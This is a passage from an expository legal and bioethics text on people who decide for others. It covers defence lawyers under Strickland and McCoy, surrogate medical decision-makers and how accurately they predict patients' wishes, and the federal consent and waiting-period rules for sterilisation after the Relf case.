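A lawyer's choice normally binds the accused even if it was a bad one. The accused can ask for a new trial by arguing that he did not receive the effective assistance of counsel that the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), he must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. He must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

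Courts presume that the lawyer acted reasonably, and a lawyer can find a tactical reason for almost anything. Gonzalez's lawyer would only have to say he liked how the magistrate judge questioned jurors. In *Nixon*, the Court said that if Corin's strategy was reasonable given the evidence, that was "the end of the matter".

Prejudice is usually even harder to prove. Gonzalez would have to show a reasonable probability that a jury chosen under a district judge would not have convicted him, and nobody knows who would have sat on it. Hill would have to show that an objection would have led to a dismissal and not just an earlier trial. The test also helps defendants least when the evidence against them is strongest. Suppose a man would have a 3 per cent chance of acquittal with a good lawyer and none with a bad one. A court is unlikely to find a reasonable probability that the good lawyer would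 have changed the verdict.

A court will presume prejudice if the lawyer entirely failed to act as the client's advocate. The Florida judges applied this rule to Corin, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not apply because he had contested evidence and jury instructions and argued that his client's life should be spared.

Courts treat guilty pleas differently. In *Lee v. United States* (2017), a lawyer had wrongly assured his client that a guilty plea would not lead to deportation. Lee was almost certain to lose at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled for him because he had shown a reasonable probability that he would have refused the plea if he had known the truth. The Court asked what Lee would have decided, rather than what a jury would have done. The English judge who awarded Mrs Etridge £2 had asked much the same question about her.

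McCoy did not have to prove prejudice. Justice Ginsburg held that the trial court violated his right as soon as it let his lawyer, English, take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. Because that right protects the accused's choice as well as his chances of acquittal, a court need not ask whether another jury would have acquitted him. A defendant whose complaint falls under *McCoy* therefore has a far better prospect of a new trial than one who must prove prejudice under *Strickland*. But the defendant must have objected, and he can object in time only if he knows what his lawyer is about to do.

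In the introduction to its standards for defence lawyers, the ABA (1993) explains that it does not intend them as criteria for deciding whether a conviction is valid. A lawyer who fails to consult his client may face professional discipline, but the conviction stands unless the client also satisfies the constitutional test.

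## Relatives who decide for patients who cannot

Joe Nixon's lawyer explained his plan to Nixon at least three times and got no answer, but a doctor treating a woman in a coma cannot explain anything to her. A relative who consents on her behalf does not cut short her thinking, because she cannot think about the decision at all. Someone else must decide, and the law has to settle who that is and what they should aim for.

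*Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) reports that close to 40 per cent of adults on medical wards and in residential hospices cannot make their own medical decisions. In some intensive care units, the share is above 90 per cent. Only 20 to 29 per cent of Americans have completed an advance directive, a document that records a person's treatment wishes, names someone to decide for her, or both. The patient is the principal, and the relative who decides for her, called her surrogate, is the intermediary. The hospital is the relying party because it needs someone's authority to operate on her or switch off a ventilator.

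### Where a surrogate's authority comes from

A patient can choose her surrogate in advance by signing a durable power of attorney for health care. "Durable" means that it remains valid after she loses capacity, which would end an ordinary agent's authority. If she has chosen nobody, a statute may supply a default surrogate, usually from a ranked list of relatives. A court can also appoint a guardian. Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), in force since January 2026, allows a listed relative to act only if the patient has no agent or suitably authorised guardian, or if neither is reasonably available.

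DeMartino and colleagues compared the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood in March 2016.

| Rule on default surrogates | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Ranked list for all medical decisions | 28 |
| Ranked list for life-sustaining treatment only | 7 |
| Default surrogate, but no compulsory order | 6 |
| Ranked list in special circumstances only, such as research | 6 |
| No provision | 4 |

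The 35 compulsory lists all gave high priority to spouses, children and parents, but differed lower down. Twenty-three states let a friend serve as surrogate, with low priority. The ranking is a rough guess about who knows the patient and cares about her, and DeMartino and colleagues found no evidence on whether it matches what patients want. Thirty jurisdictions required the surrogate to be capable of making complex medical decisions, but none told doctors how to judge this in someone who was not their patient.

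More states have since passed such laws. Wisconsin's hospital association cites an American Bar Association count of at least 46 (WHA, 2026). Wisconsin's law took effect on 1 June 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, replaced its 1993 model with the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023).

In Delaware, a default surrogate's decision takes effect without a judge's approval. Under *Del. Code tit. 16 § 2512*, the health professional may first require the surrogate to declare, under penalty of perjury, the facts that give her authority. The professional may also turn to the next person on the list if he reasonably finds that she is unwilling or unable to carry out her duties. A Delaware hospital can thus question the intermediary, while a house seller in New South Wales doesn't need to. But the professional who checks the surrogate may also have recommended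 the treatment, and he may be quicker to doubt a relative who refuses it.

### The order of the standards

Suppose a retired teacher has a severe stroke and can no longer swallow, and her doctors propose a feeding tube. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham, 2020) describes the usual guidelines, under which her surrogate should look first for a written advance directive. If she refused tube feeding in writing, the surrogate should follow that refusal.

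If the patient left no written instructions, her daughter tries to choose what her mother would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. She might remember her mother coming home from a nursing home and saying that she would never want to live like that. If the daughter knows too little about what her mother would have wanted, she turns to the best-interests standard and asks which option would be best for her mother, considering pain, the chance of recovery and whatever pleasures remain.

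Braun, Naik and McCullough distinguish two things a surrogate can do that are both called substituted judgment. If the mother once said "no feeding tube", the daughter is only reporting a decision. If the daughter has only the remark about the nursing home to go on, she has to make the decision herself, and she can get it wrong even if she remembers the remark exactly.

Legislators sometimes bar any surrogate from deciding. According to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026), nobody in that state may withhold the food and liquids a patient needs to stay alive unless she specifically directed it in her advance directive. So in Oklahoma the daughter probably could not refuse the tube on the basis of the remark about the nursing home, however well she understood it. American federal rules on sterilisation also do not accept a relative's consent.

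### In England the doctor usually decides

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, being next of kin does not give a relative the power to consent for a patient. An adult who still has capacity can appoint an attorney for health decisions. The Court of Protection can also appoint a deputy, but a deputy may not refuse life-sustaining treatment. Otherwise, the doctor responsible for the treatment normally decides.

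A valid advance decision to refuse the treatment binds the doctor. If there is none, he must act in the patient's best interests, which the 2005 Act defines more broadly than American writers usually do. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Where practicable, he must also consult the people who care for her. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes British law as combining standards that the usual framework applies in sequence. *Dialysis decisions concerning cognitively impaired adults*, a review of mainly American writings, cautions that "best interests" in those writings is often an ethical principle, not the test in the Act.

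An American doctor asks the teacher's daughter what her mother would choose, and her answer normally decides the matter. An English doctor asks the same question but weighs her answer with everything else. The two doctors will often reach the same result, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* (2013) that a patient's best interests should be considered from the patient's point of view. But if the daughter is mistaken or has motives of her own, the American hospital can point to her consent, while the English doctor has to defend his own judgement.

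### How often surrogates predict correctly

Substituted judgment assumes that relatives know roughly what patients would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found by searching PubMed, the Cochrane Library and the reference lists of papers.

In these studies, a patient who could still decide said whether she would want a particular treatment in a hypothetical illness. Her surrogate predicted her answer, and the researchers counted how often the two agreed. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that these results undermine the claim that relying on surrogates is justified by their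 ability to predict patients' wishes. They suggested studying whether surrogates benefit patients or families in ways unrelated to accuracy.

Whether 68 per cent is good depends on how well someone who knew nothing about the patient would do. Layde and colleagues (1995), in *Surrogates' predictions of seriously ill patients' resuscitation preferences*, make a comparison possible. They asked 1,226 pairs whether the patient would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped. Surrogates got it wrong for 16 per cent of the patients who wanted it and for half of those who didn't. For every 200 patients, that gives roughly these numbers:

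| | Surrogate predicts yes | Surrogate predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| Patient wants CPR | 119 | 23 |
| Patient does not want CPR | 29 | 29 |

The surrogates were right about 148 of the 200, or 74 per cent. A stranger who answered "yes" every time would have been right about 142, or 71 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for agreement by luck. If surrogates had given the same proportion of yeses and noes at random, they would have matched the patients about 60 per cent of the time, so

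κ = (0.74 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.35,

where 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. The relatives did know something that the stranger did not, because they picked out half of the patients who would refuse. But a patient who didn't want CPR had no better chance of a correct answer from her own surrogate than from a coin.

Later work has not changed the picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, reports accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71 per cent and half of the results between 64 and 75. Two small studies it includes from the 1990s conflict with the finding that talking makes no difference. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher.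 *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

### What a hypothetical scenario leaves out

Researchers cannot run the same test on real decisions, because a patient who could check her surrogate's answer would not need a surrogate. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, an American quiz show in which couples guess each other's answers, and criticises researchers for focusing so much on how often surrogates "get it right" that they miss how surrogates actually decide. The family of a patient in intensive care, for example, may hear a new prognosis every morning and can try a treatment for three days before deciding whether to continue. The choice of scenario also affects the score. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies,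 found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences better in more extreme scenarios and when researchers forced them to choose.

The patient's own answer is an imperfect yardstick too. Sitting in a clinic, she may refuse a treatment that she would accept if she were ill. Let s be the chance that her answer matches what she would really choose, and a the chance that her surrogate's prediction does. With yes-or-no questions and independent mistakes, the two people's answers agree with probability

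as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

If s is 85 per cent, an invented figure, and patients' and surrogates' mistakes are independent, then 68 per cent agreement implies that surrogates are right about the real choice 76 per cent of the time. In that case, the experiments understate how accurate relatives are. But the mistakes may not be independent. A daughter who repeats what her mother once said will repeat any mistake her mother made about herself, and her answer will still be scored as correct.

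The dialysis review mentions a study of real decisions that compared patients who had chosen to stop dialysis with patients for whom someone else had made that choice. The two groups differed little in the type, site or duration of their dialysis, and the researchers took this as a sign that surrogates generally used substituted judgment wisely. But the groups could look alike even if many individual decisions were wrong, and the study included only cases in which dialysis was stopped.

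### A trial of advance directives

If relatives guess badly, an obvious remedy is to show them what the patient wrote. Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Advance directives as acts of communication* with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each paired with a surrogate the patient had chosen. Most of the surrogates were spouses, and 29 per cent were the patients' children.

The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted without any help whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. In the other four groups, surrogates first read a directive the patient had completed, which covered either particular scenarios or the patient's values. For each type of directive, the pairs in one group also discussed it, and those in the other did not.

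None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment. With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed a small improvement, but not one large enough to make surrogates reliable. Directives can still be useful, because a doctor can follow a clear written refusal without asking anyone to predict what the patient would want, and a directive that names a surrogate settles who decides.

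When the patient had not already completed a directive, discussion did improve how well the surrogate seemed to understand her wishes and how comfortable the pair felt. Hospitals should therefore be wary of assuming that a confident relative is right about what the patient wants.

### The case against substituted judgment

The moral case for substituted judgment rests on autonomy. The patient has a right to decide, and her surrogate exercises it for her. This works only if she had a fairly stable preference, her surrogate can discover it, and she wanted it to govern her care, and critics doubt each of these conditions.

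The accuracy studies cast doubt on whether surrogates can discover the patient's preference. That preference may also change, because people adapt to illnesses they once thought unbearable. Many patients also say they don't want their earlier preferences to be decisive. *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* (Sudore and Fried, 2010) argues that doctors should spend less effort on getting patients to choose treatments years ahead and more on preparing them and their surrogates to decide when the time comes.

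Some critics would set limits using a best interests standard drawn from community norms. Others would have families and doctors reconstruct the patient's life story and choose what fits her dignity and individuality. Both proposals have drawbacks. In Layde and colleagues' data, a norm of always attempting resuscitation would have suited 71 per cent of patients but none of the rest, whereas relatives identified half of those it did not suit. A life story preserves what was particular about the patient, but two siblings can tell it differently, and a doctor has no way to decide between their versions.

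Few people in the field are ready to abandon the standard. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses replies to Brudney, a sceptic who stressed the "irreducible uncertainty" of many of these situations. Even commentators who shared his doubts were reluctant to give up the idea that a person's own values should shape her care.

### Patients who want their relatives to have leeway

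A surrogate's authority need not depend on accurate prediction, and the accuracy studies are most damaging when it does. A woman may want her husband to decide because he will have to live with the result, or because she trusts him to respond to facts she cannot foresee. He would then be using discretion she gave him, much as the mechanic does when a buyer tells him to buy the car if he likes it.

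*Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) draws on two American hospital studies that asked patients how resuscitation decisions should be made if they lost capacity. Among 513 older patients, 71 per cent preferred to leave the decision to their family and physician, even over their own stated preference, as did 78 per cent of 646 seriously ill patients. Patients who did not want to be resuscitated were more likely to leave the decision to others, although Layde and colleagues had found that surrogates were wrong about what half of such patients wanted. Perhaps these patients cared less about the outcome than their refusal suggests, or trusted their families to know their wishes.

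The question paired the family with the physician, so the answers don't show that patients would give relatives full discretion. Opinion was more divided when Rid, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 patients about their goals for *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (2014). About 39 per cent thought it most important to get the treatments they wanted or avoid those they didn't. Another 20 per cent put sparing their family stress or expense first, 15 per cent most wanted their family to help decide, and a quarter did not single out any goal.

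These surveys are a good reason not to judge surrogates on accuracy alone, but they don't authorise any particular surrogate to depart from his patient's wishes. If the patient never said that he could, someone has to predict whether she would have allowed it. In the two groups that Puchalski and colleagues studied, assuming that every patient wanted leeway would have been wrong for 22 per cent of one group and 29 per cent of the other. That is not much better than the 32 per cent error rate for predictions of treatment choices. Rid and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients how they want others to decide, as well as which treatments they want, and record the answer. A patient who answers gives her surrogate something close to an ordinary agent's authority.

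### What deciding does to the surrogate

Leeway also burdens the person who receives it. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, found 40 studies of how making treatment decisions affected surrogates, with data on 2,854 of them. In the quantitative studies, at least a third suffered emotionally as a result. The most common complaints were stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly, and these typically lasted months and sometimes years. Nine studies reported that a few surrogates also benefited, for example from the satisfaction of supporting the patient.

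Relatives would probably have felt some of this distress even if they had not had to decide. Most of the decisions concerned the end of life, and the researchers could not always separate the effect of deciding from grief. Nine of the studies had response rates below 50 per cent, and another nine did not report a response rate.

Surrogates often said that knowing what the patient wanted made the experience easier. So a conversation about treatment may be worth having even if it doesn't improve the surrogate's predictions. This finding also complicates the case for giving surrogates leeway, because a patient who tells her son to use his own judgement may give him more to feel guilty about. If she most wants to spare him, she might do better to tell him plainly what to choose and add that she will not mind if he has to choose differently.

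### The UN committee's objection

Another objection is that nobody should decide for someone else at all. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the treaty told governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which the person decides for herself with whatever help she needs. A friend might explain the options in simple words, a hospital might provide a communication board, or a doctor might come back in the afternoon, when she is more alert.

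The committee's objection applies strongly to many people whom hospitals classify as incapable. A man with mild dementia may be unable to follow a ten-minute explanation but able to say, after three short ones, that he doesn't want the operation. A surrogate's signature is quicker to get than his answer, so staff who can get one have less reason to keep explaining the operation to him.

But support cannot help a deeply unconscious patient, because she is making no decision that others could support. When considerable effort fails to reveal what a person wants, the committee requires decisions to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than a judgement about her best interests. For an unconscious patient, this standard is hard to distinguish from substituted judgment, and relatives would presumably be no better at applying it. When Australia ratified the treaty, it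 declared that it understands the text to allow substitute decisions as a last resort, with safeguards.

Graham discusses patients between these extremes. Some people with severe brain injuries appear unresponsive but have "covert awareness", which researchers have detected by asking them to imagine an action while a scanner records their brain activity. Such a patient may still have values, and those values may have changed since her injury. Graham argues that her surrogate should consider how she is likely to experience her condition now, rather than what she used to say. This respects the patient as she is now, but the surrogate has to estimate the state of mind of someone who cannot report it, and her past statements may be the best evidence available.

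### Projection, conflict and family disputes

Surrogates may go wrong by attributing their own wishes to the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would choose. Their predictions were similar to their own choices. This is not always a mistake, since couples often agree. If a husband and wife would make the same choice 70 per cent of the time, the husband could predict hers with 70 per cent accuracy by consulting only his own wishes. An accuracy of 68 per cent therefore doesn't prove that surrogates know anything particular about the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* makes the related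 point that nobody knows how much of a prediction comes from knowledge of the individual and how much from a shared background.

Conflicts of interest are harder to spot because the patient cannot complain. Thirty-five states restrict or bar health care providers from serving as surrogates, usually with an exception for the patient's own relatives. A priority list that Medical Futility Blog (2024) reproduced skips anyone reported for abuse or neglect, and anyone who a probate court finds is deciding against the patient's instructions. These rules address gross misconduct, but removing ordinary conflicts as well would disqualify a large share of families, because a son may stand to inherit the house, or may live on his mother's pension and need her alive.

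Picking a different relative can do little to remove a financial conflict of interest, as the case of Terri Schiavo shows. Schiavo, a Florida woman, suffered severe brain damage in 1990. Her husband wanted to remove her feeding tube and her parents wanted to keep it. A state appeals court observed in 2001 that her husband would inherit what remained of a malpractice award if she died while they were married, but that her parents presumably would if he divorced her first. The courts decided the case on evidence of what she had said before her collapse. Doctors removed the tube for the last time in March 2005, and she died that month.

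Most disputes never get that far, and 22 states have rules for settling them. Fourteen follow the majority when surrogates of equal rank disagree, and seven require consensus. If a widow's four children split evenly, majority rule cannot settle the dispute. Under a consensus rule, any one of them can block a decision, so in practice treatment often continues. West Virginia avoids the problem by letting the attending doctor or an advanced nurse practitioner choose the person who seems best qualified, even if someone else is higher on the list.

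### Guardians whom nobody checks

A court-appointed guardian can abuse the role even after a judge has examined the case, and judges have limited means to find out what happens afterward. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia since 1990. In 20 closed cases that it examined, guardians had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. The office could not tell how common such abuse was.

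The same investigators tested how carefully four states screened people applying to be guardians. They invented two applicants, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the certification requirements in all four states.

Guardians can abuse medical powers as well as financial ones. Steven Stryker, aged 75, died in a Florida hospital in May 2019 after staff followed a do-not-resuscitate order that his professional guardian had signed against his wishes. He could say that he wanted to live, but the hospital treated her signature as decisive.

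## Sterilisation, where the law refuses another person's consent

American federal funding rules don't accept a guardian's signature, like the one in Steven Stryker's case, as consent to sterilisation. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for the operation only if the patient consents in person, and normally only after she has waited 30 days. She is the principal. The doctor and the person who takes her consent are intermediaries who certify only that she made the decision herself, and the state agency that pays the bill is the relying party. The rules also apply to men, but most of the argument concerns women who want the operation straight after giving birth.

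### An X on a paper

In June 1973, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf were 12 and 14, though accounts differ on which was older. They lived in Montgomery, Alabama, where welfare workers had steered them to a federally funded family planning clinic. According to Time magazine, the clinic injected them every three months with Depo-Provera, a drug then being tested as a contraceptive. Soon after the drug was banned, two nurses visited the family's home while the girls' father was out.

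Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf's mother could not read. She recalled the nurses telling her that the girls had to go to hospital for more shots and that she had to sign something. "I put an X on a paper," she told Ebony magazine, in an article reproduced in the American Social History Project's *The Involuntary Sterilization of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf*. The paper was a consent form for surgery, and the next day surgeons tied both girls' fallopian tubes. The clinic insisted that it had explained the operation properly. Mrs Relf denied this, and her husband told a Senate subcommittee that he had not wanted the operation.

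Federal officials had already printed guidelines that would have barred the sterilisation of anyone who could not legally consent for themselves, but after a dispute inside the administration they sent the guidelines to a warehouse.

### What the judge decided

In February 1974 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) issued regulations under which a mentally incompetent patient could be sterilised without her own consent if her "representative" requested the operation and both a review committee and a court approved. Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked this arrangement the following month in *Relf v. Weinberger*. The lead plaintiff was Katie Relf, who had escaped sterilisation by locking herself in her room. Gesell had ruled that her two sisters could not seek an order about future operations because they had already been sterilised.

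Congress had paid for family planning on condition that it was voluntary. Gesell held that a voluntary decision requires information and the mental competence to appreciate it. Even if state law accepted a representative's consent, that consent could not "impute voluntariness to the individual actually undergoing irreversible sterilization". Even if a committee and a court established that the operation was good for a patient, they could not establish that she had chosen it.

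On its own, this reasoning would rule out most surgery on unconscious patients, who don't choose their operations either. Gesell's ruling was narrower because it rested on the wording of the family planning statutes and on the seriousness of permanently ending someone's ability to have children. He didn't decide whether Congress could pay for involuntary sterilisation.

He also found that officials and doctors had pressured competent adults to be sterilised. Federal programmes were paying for an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 sterilisations of low-income people a year, and an unknown number of patients had agreed under threat of losing welfare benefits. One woman's doctor had refused to treat her unless she let him sterilise her after the birth. Gesell ordered staff to tell all patients at the outset that they would not lose benefits if they refused, and required the same notice at the top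 of the consent form. He rejected the plaintiffs' request for a hearing before each operation and did not order a waiting period.

In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set the ruling aside because HEW had withdrawn the disputed regulations and planned to write new ones. The ban on consent by others now rests on those later regulations, most of which date from 1978.

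### The federal funding rules

The regulations control payment, so they don't apply to operations without federal funding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), Medicaid pays for a sterilisation only if the patient is at least 21 when she consents and does not count as mentally incompetent. The operation must take place at least 30 days, but no more than 180, after she consents. Medicaid does not pay for the sterilisation of prisoners or of patients in mental hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* sets the same minimum age and waiting period for federally funded family planning projects.

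The wait falls to 72 hours for emergency abdominal surgery or a premature birth, but in the case of a premature birth the patient must have signed at least 30 days before her due date. For a woman due on 1 June, the rules work like this:

| She signs on | She gives birth on | Can Medicaid pay for sterilisation at the birth? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 June | Yes |
| 10 April | 20 April | Yes, under the exception for premature birth |
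| 10 May | 1 June | No, only 22 days have passed |
| 1 December | 1 June | No, her consent has expired |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed consent* lists what the person taking a woman's consent to sterilisation must explain aloud, including temporary methods of birth control, the risks of surgery, and her right to change her mind without losing care or benefits. She may bring a witness of her choice. Nobody may take her consent while she is in labour, seeking an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or drugs that affect her awareness. Medicaid doesn't require compliance with any state law that calls for a husband's consent.

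The consent form must be the prescribed one or another that the government has approved. The person who takes the patient's consent and the doctor who operates each certify on the form that, as far as they know, she appeared competent and chose sterilisation knowingly and voluntarily. Lord Nicholls thought it too intrusive to ask solicitors for a similar assurance about wives. Even a doctor who is certain on every point cannot shorten the 30-day wait, whereas a solicitor in New South Wales can end a house buyer's cooling-off period with a certificate.

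Medicaid won't pay for a hysterectomy that a surgeon performs only to sterilise the patient, but the rules are looser when there is another medical reason. The patient "or her representative" need only acknowledge in writing that she will be unable to have children, and there is no 30-day wait. That is sensible when she has cancer, but it makes her protection depend on the purpose the surgeon gives for the operation.

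### Why one safeguard was not enough

A ban on consent by others would have protected the Relf sisters, but it doesn't protect an adult who signs under pressure. Nial Ruth Cox's case in North Carolina in 1965 involved one problem or the other, depending on which account is right. Time reported that somebody had persuaded her mother that the operation's effects were temporary. In Ebony, Cox said that she had agreed herself, after being told the same thing and warned that her family would otherwise lose its welfare payments.

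Hospitals could also exploit the timing of childbirth. Science for the People's *Fighting Sterilization Abuse* describes a lawsuit by ten Chicana women in Los Angeles who said that staff had coerced or deceived them into sterilisation, in some cases by handing them consent forms during labour. The hospital won the case. Some doctors were open about their motives, including one quoted by the Guttmacher Institute who resented supporting poor patients' children through his taxes and said, "I want to put an end to their reproduction."

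A waiting period gives a woman who signs because a doctor is standing over her time to go home, talk to someone she trusts, and withdraw her consent. It helps less if she faces a continuing threat to her benefits, or if she believes the operation is reversible and nobody corrects her. It doesn't help a patient who cannot understand what sterilisation is, so a wait could not replace the ban on consent by others.

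It is less clear why the wait should last 30 days. The ban on taking consent during labour already covers some of the worst cases. HEW originally required a 72-hour wait and extended it to 30 days in 1978, according to Medical Xpress (2014). That February, GAO's *Observations on HEW's Controls over Sterilizations in Region III* (1978) had reported no flagrant abuse in Pennsylvania, where controls seemed to be working. The congressional auditors were more worried that HEW was failing to check whether states used the right consent forms, a problem that a longer wait doesn't fix.

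### The case for decisions no one may make for another

Sterilisation is a good candidate for a decision that only the patient may make. It is meant to be permanent, and it is rarely urgent because she can usually use temporary contraception. The people most likely to sign for her may also have their own reasons to prevent a pregnancy, since her parents might have to bring up the child and welfare officials might have to pay for it. Raz's independence condition applies especially strongly here, because few people would want someone else, however wise, to decide whether they can have children.

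Refusing every substitute's consent also rules out sterilisation for a woman who will never be able to consent, even if pregnancy would endanger her life and she cannot tolerate other contraceptives. Her mother could authorise risky heart surgery for her, but Medicaid would not accept her mother's consent to sterilisation. A judge could examine such cases individually, as HEW first proposed.

The history of official approval is the best argument against that proposal. North Carolina set up a state Eugenics Board in 1933, and in 1973 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 22 states whose laws still permitted the forced sterilisation of people they called "mentally defective". So committees and courts were not obviously safer than relatives. A ban will sometimes deny a woman an operation that would have helped her, but until she becomes pregnant, somebody can still look for another way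 to protect her. If a judge wrongly approves the operation, the loss of her fertility is usually permanent.

### What the wait costs

Many women want to be sterilised during the hospital stay in which they give birth. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30 to 50 per cent of those who ask for the operation, more than 350,000 patients a year, go home without it. In one Chicago study, only 51.1 per cent of 231 patients with a documented plan had the operation immediately after the birth. The national figures include privately insured patients, so they overstate how many patients the Medicaid rules could have affected.

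Some of these women were anaemic, some hospitals had no operating theatre free, and some patients chose to put the operation off. But several studies found that the most common reason women didn't have the operation was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form. This doesn't show how many would have had it without the wait. A patient may lack a valid form because she signed it too late, but also because nobody offered her one or a clerk filled it in wrongly. A woman who puts the operation off may have changed her mind, and the wait is partly meant to give her time to do so.

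The rule is hardest on women who get little medical care during pregnancy. To have the operation before leaving hospital, a Medicaid patient must normally have seen someone who could take her consent at least a month earlier. According to *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception*, women on lower incomes and women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get the operation they want after childbirth, and the wait is one plausible reason. Missing the chance used to be especially serious because many women's pregnancy-related Medicaid coverage ended shortly after delivery, as Medical Xpress reported in 2014.

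*Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients who could not get a tubal ligation after giving birth. Within 27 months, 17 per cent were pregnant again, whereas the operation fails in only about 0.5 per cent of cases. The pregnancy rate may differ in other groups of patients, and some of the women may have welcomed the pregnancy.

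These studies count the operations that women missed, but not the unwanted sterilisations that the wait prevented. Suppose the wait stops 100 of every 1,000 Medicaid patients who want the operation from having it (an invented figure). If 17 per cent of them become pregnant, the wait leads to about 17 pregnancies. Someone who considers an unwanted sterilisation five times as bad as an unwanted pregnancy should then support the wait only if it prevents at least

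17 / 5 = 3.4

unwanted sterilisations per 1,000 patients. In a hospital where staff press poor women to agree, it could easily do so. Where staff respect what patients say, it probably doesn't.

### The dispute over reform

Privately insured women face no federal wait. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Pregnancy Experts Call for Medicaid Policy Change* (2021) describes an article in a Lancet journal that called the rules discriminatory, and *Time to change Medicaid sterilization wait period* (2015) reports a similar complaint that the rules violate "healthcare justice". The critics also call the rules paternalistic. A woman with a well-paid job can decide in her eighth month of pregnancy and have the operation at the birth, while a cleaner on Medicaid, however sure she is, cannot if she decides a few days too late.

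Defenders of the rules can point to abuses that continued after 1974. Federal investigators found that the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, had not followed the post-*Relf* guidelines, according to the American Social History Project's *Involuntary Female Sterilization in the Twentieth Century*. *Forced Sterilization in California* reports that forced sterilisation continued in California's prisons until 2010. The state set up a programme in 2021 to pay victims up to $25,000 each.

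These abuses are a good reason to keep some protection, but a weaker reason for a 30-day wait that applies only to patients with public insurance. The Indian Health Service ignored the rules it already had, and a federal funding rule cannot stop a prison from paying for the operation with other money. There is also little evidence of what the wait achieved nationally. Researchers writing in The Laconia Daily Sun found that the *Relf* case and the new consent rules slowed the growth of female sterilisation without reversing it. The rate rose from about 5 per cent in 1970 to 13 per cent in 1975 and, after a brief pause, kept climbing. By 1990 nearly a quarter of married women aged 15 to 49 had had the operation, though these figures don't distinguish women who wanted it from women who didn't.

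One way to end the inequality is to make everyone wait. The New York City Administrative Code's *Standards Governing the Performance of Sterilizations* requires a 30-day wait before every sterilisation in the city, though patients can waive it in some circumstances. California also has a 30-day wait, which many patients can shorten to 72 hours, but patients with state insurance cannot.

Reformers have mostly wanted to loosen the federal rules instead. The *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) would lower the minimum age to 18, keep a consent form valid for a year, let women consent while seeking an abortion, and change the length of the wait. The exception for premature births supports the case for a shorter wait, because it requires only 72 hours even though an early birth doesn't reduce the time a woman needs to think. A 72-hour wait for all patients, together with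 the ban on taking consent in labour, would keep a woman from agreeing under pressure and having the operation the same day. But it would give her less time to get away from a doctor or relative who kept pressing her.

The federal minimum age was still 21 in June 2026, and in August the consent form in the Code of Federal Regulations still required a 30-day wait, or 72 hours in the exceptional cases.

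### Disabled women who want the operation

The ban on consent by others can also stop a disabled woman from consenting for herself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* treats a person as mentally incompetent if a court has declared her so "for any purpose", unless a court has also declared her competent for purposes that include consenting to sterilisation. Suppose a judge declares a woman incompetent because she cannot manage her money. She has two children, wants no more, and understands what the operation does. Medicaid will not accept her guardian's consent, and it will not accept hers until a court declares her competent to give it. The UN committee's case for supported decision-making fits her well, because she may need only a patient explanation.

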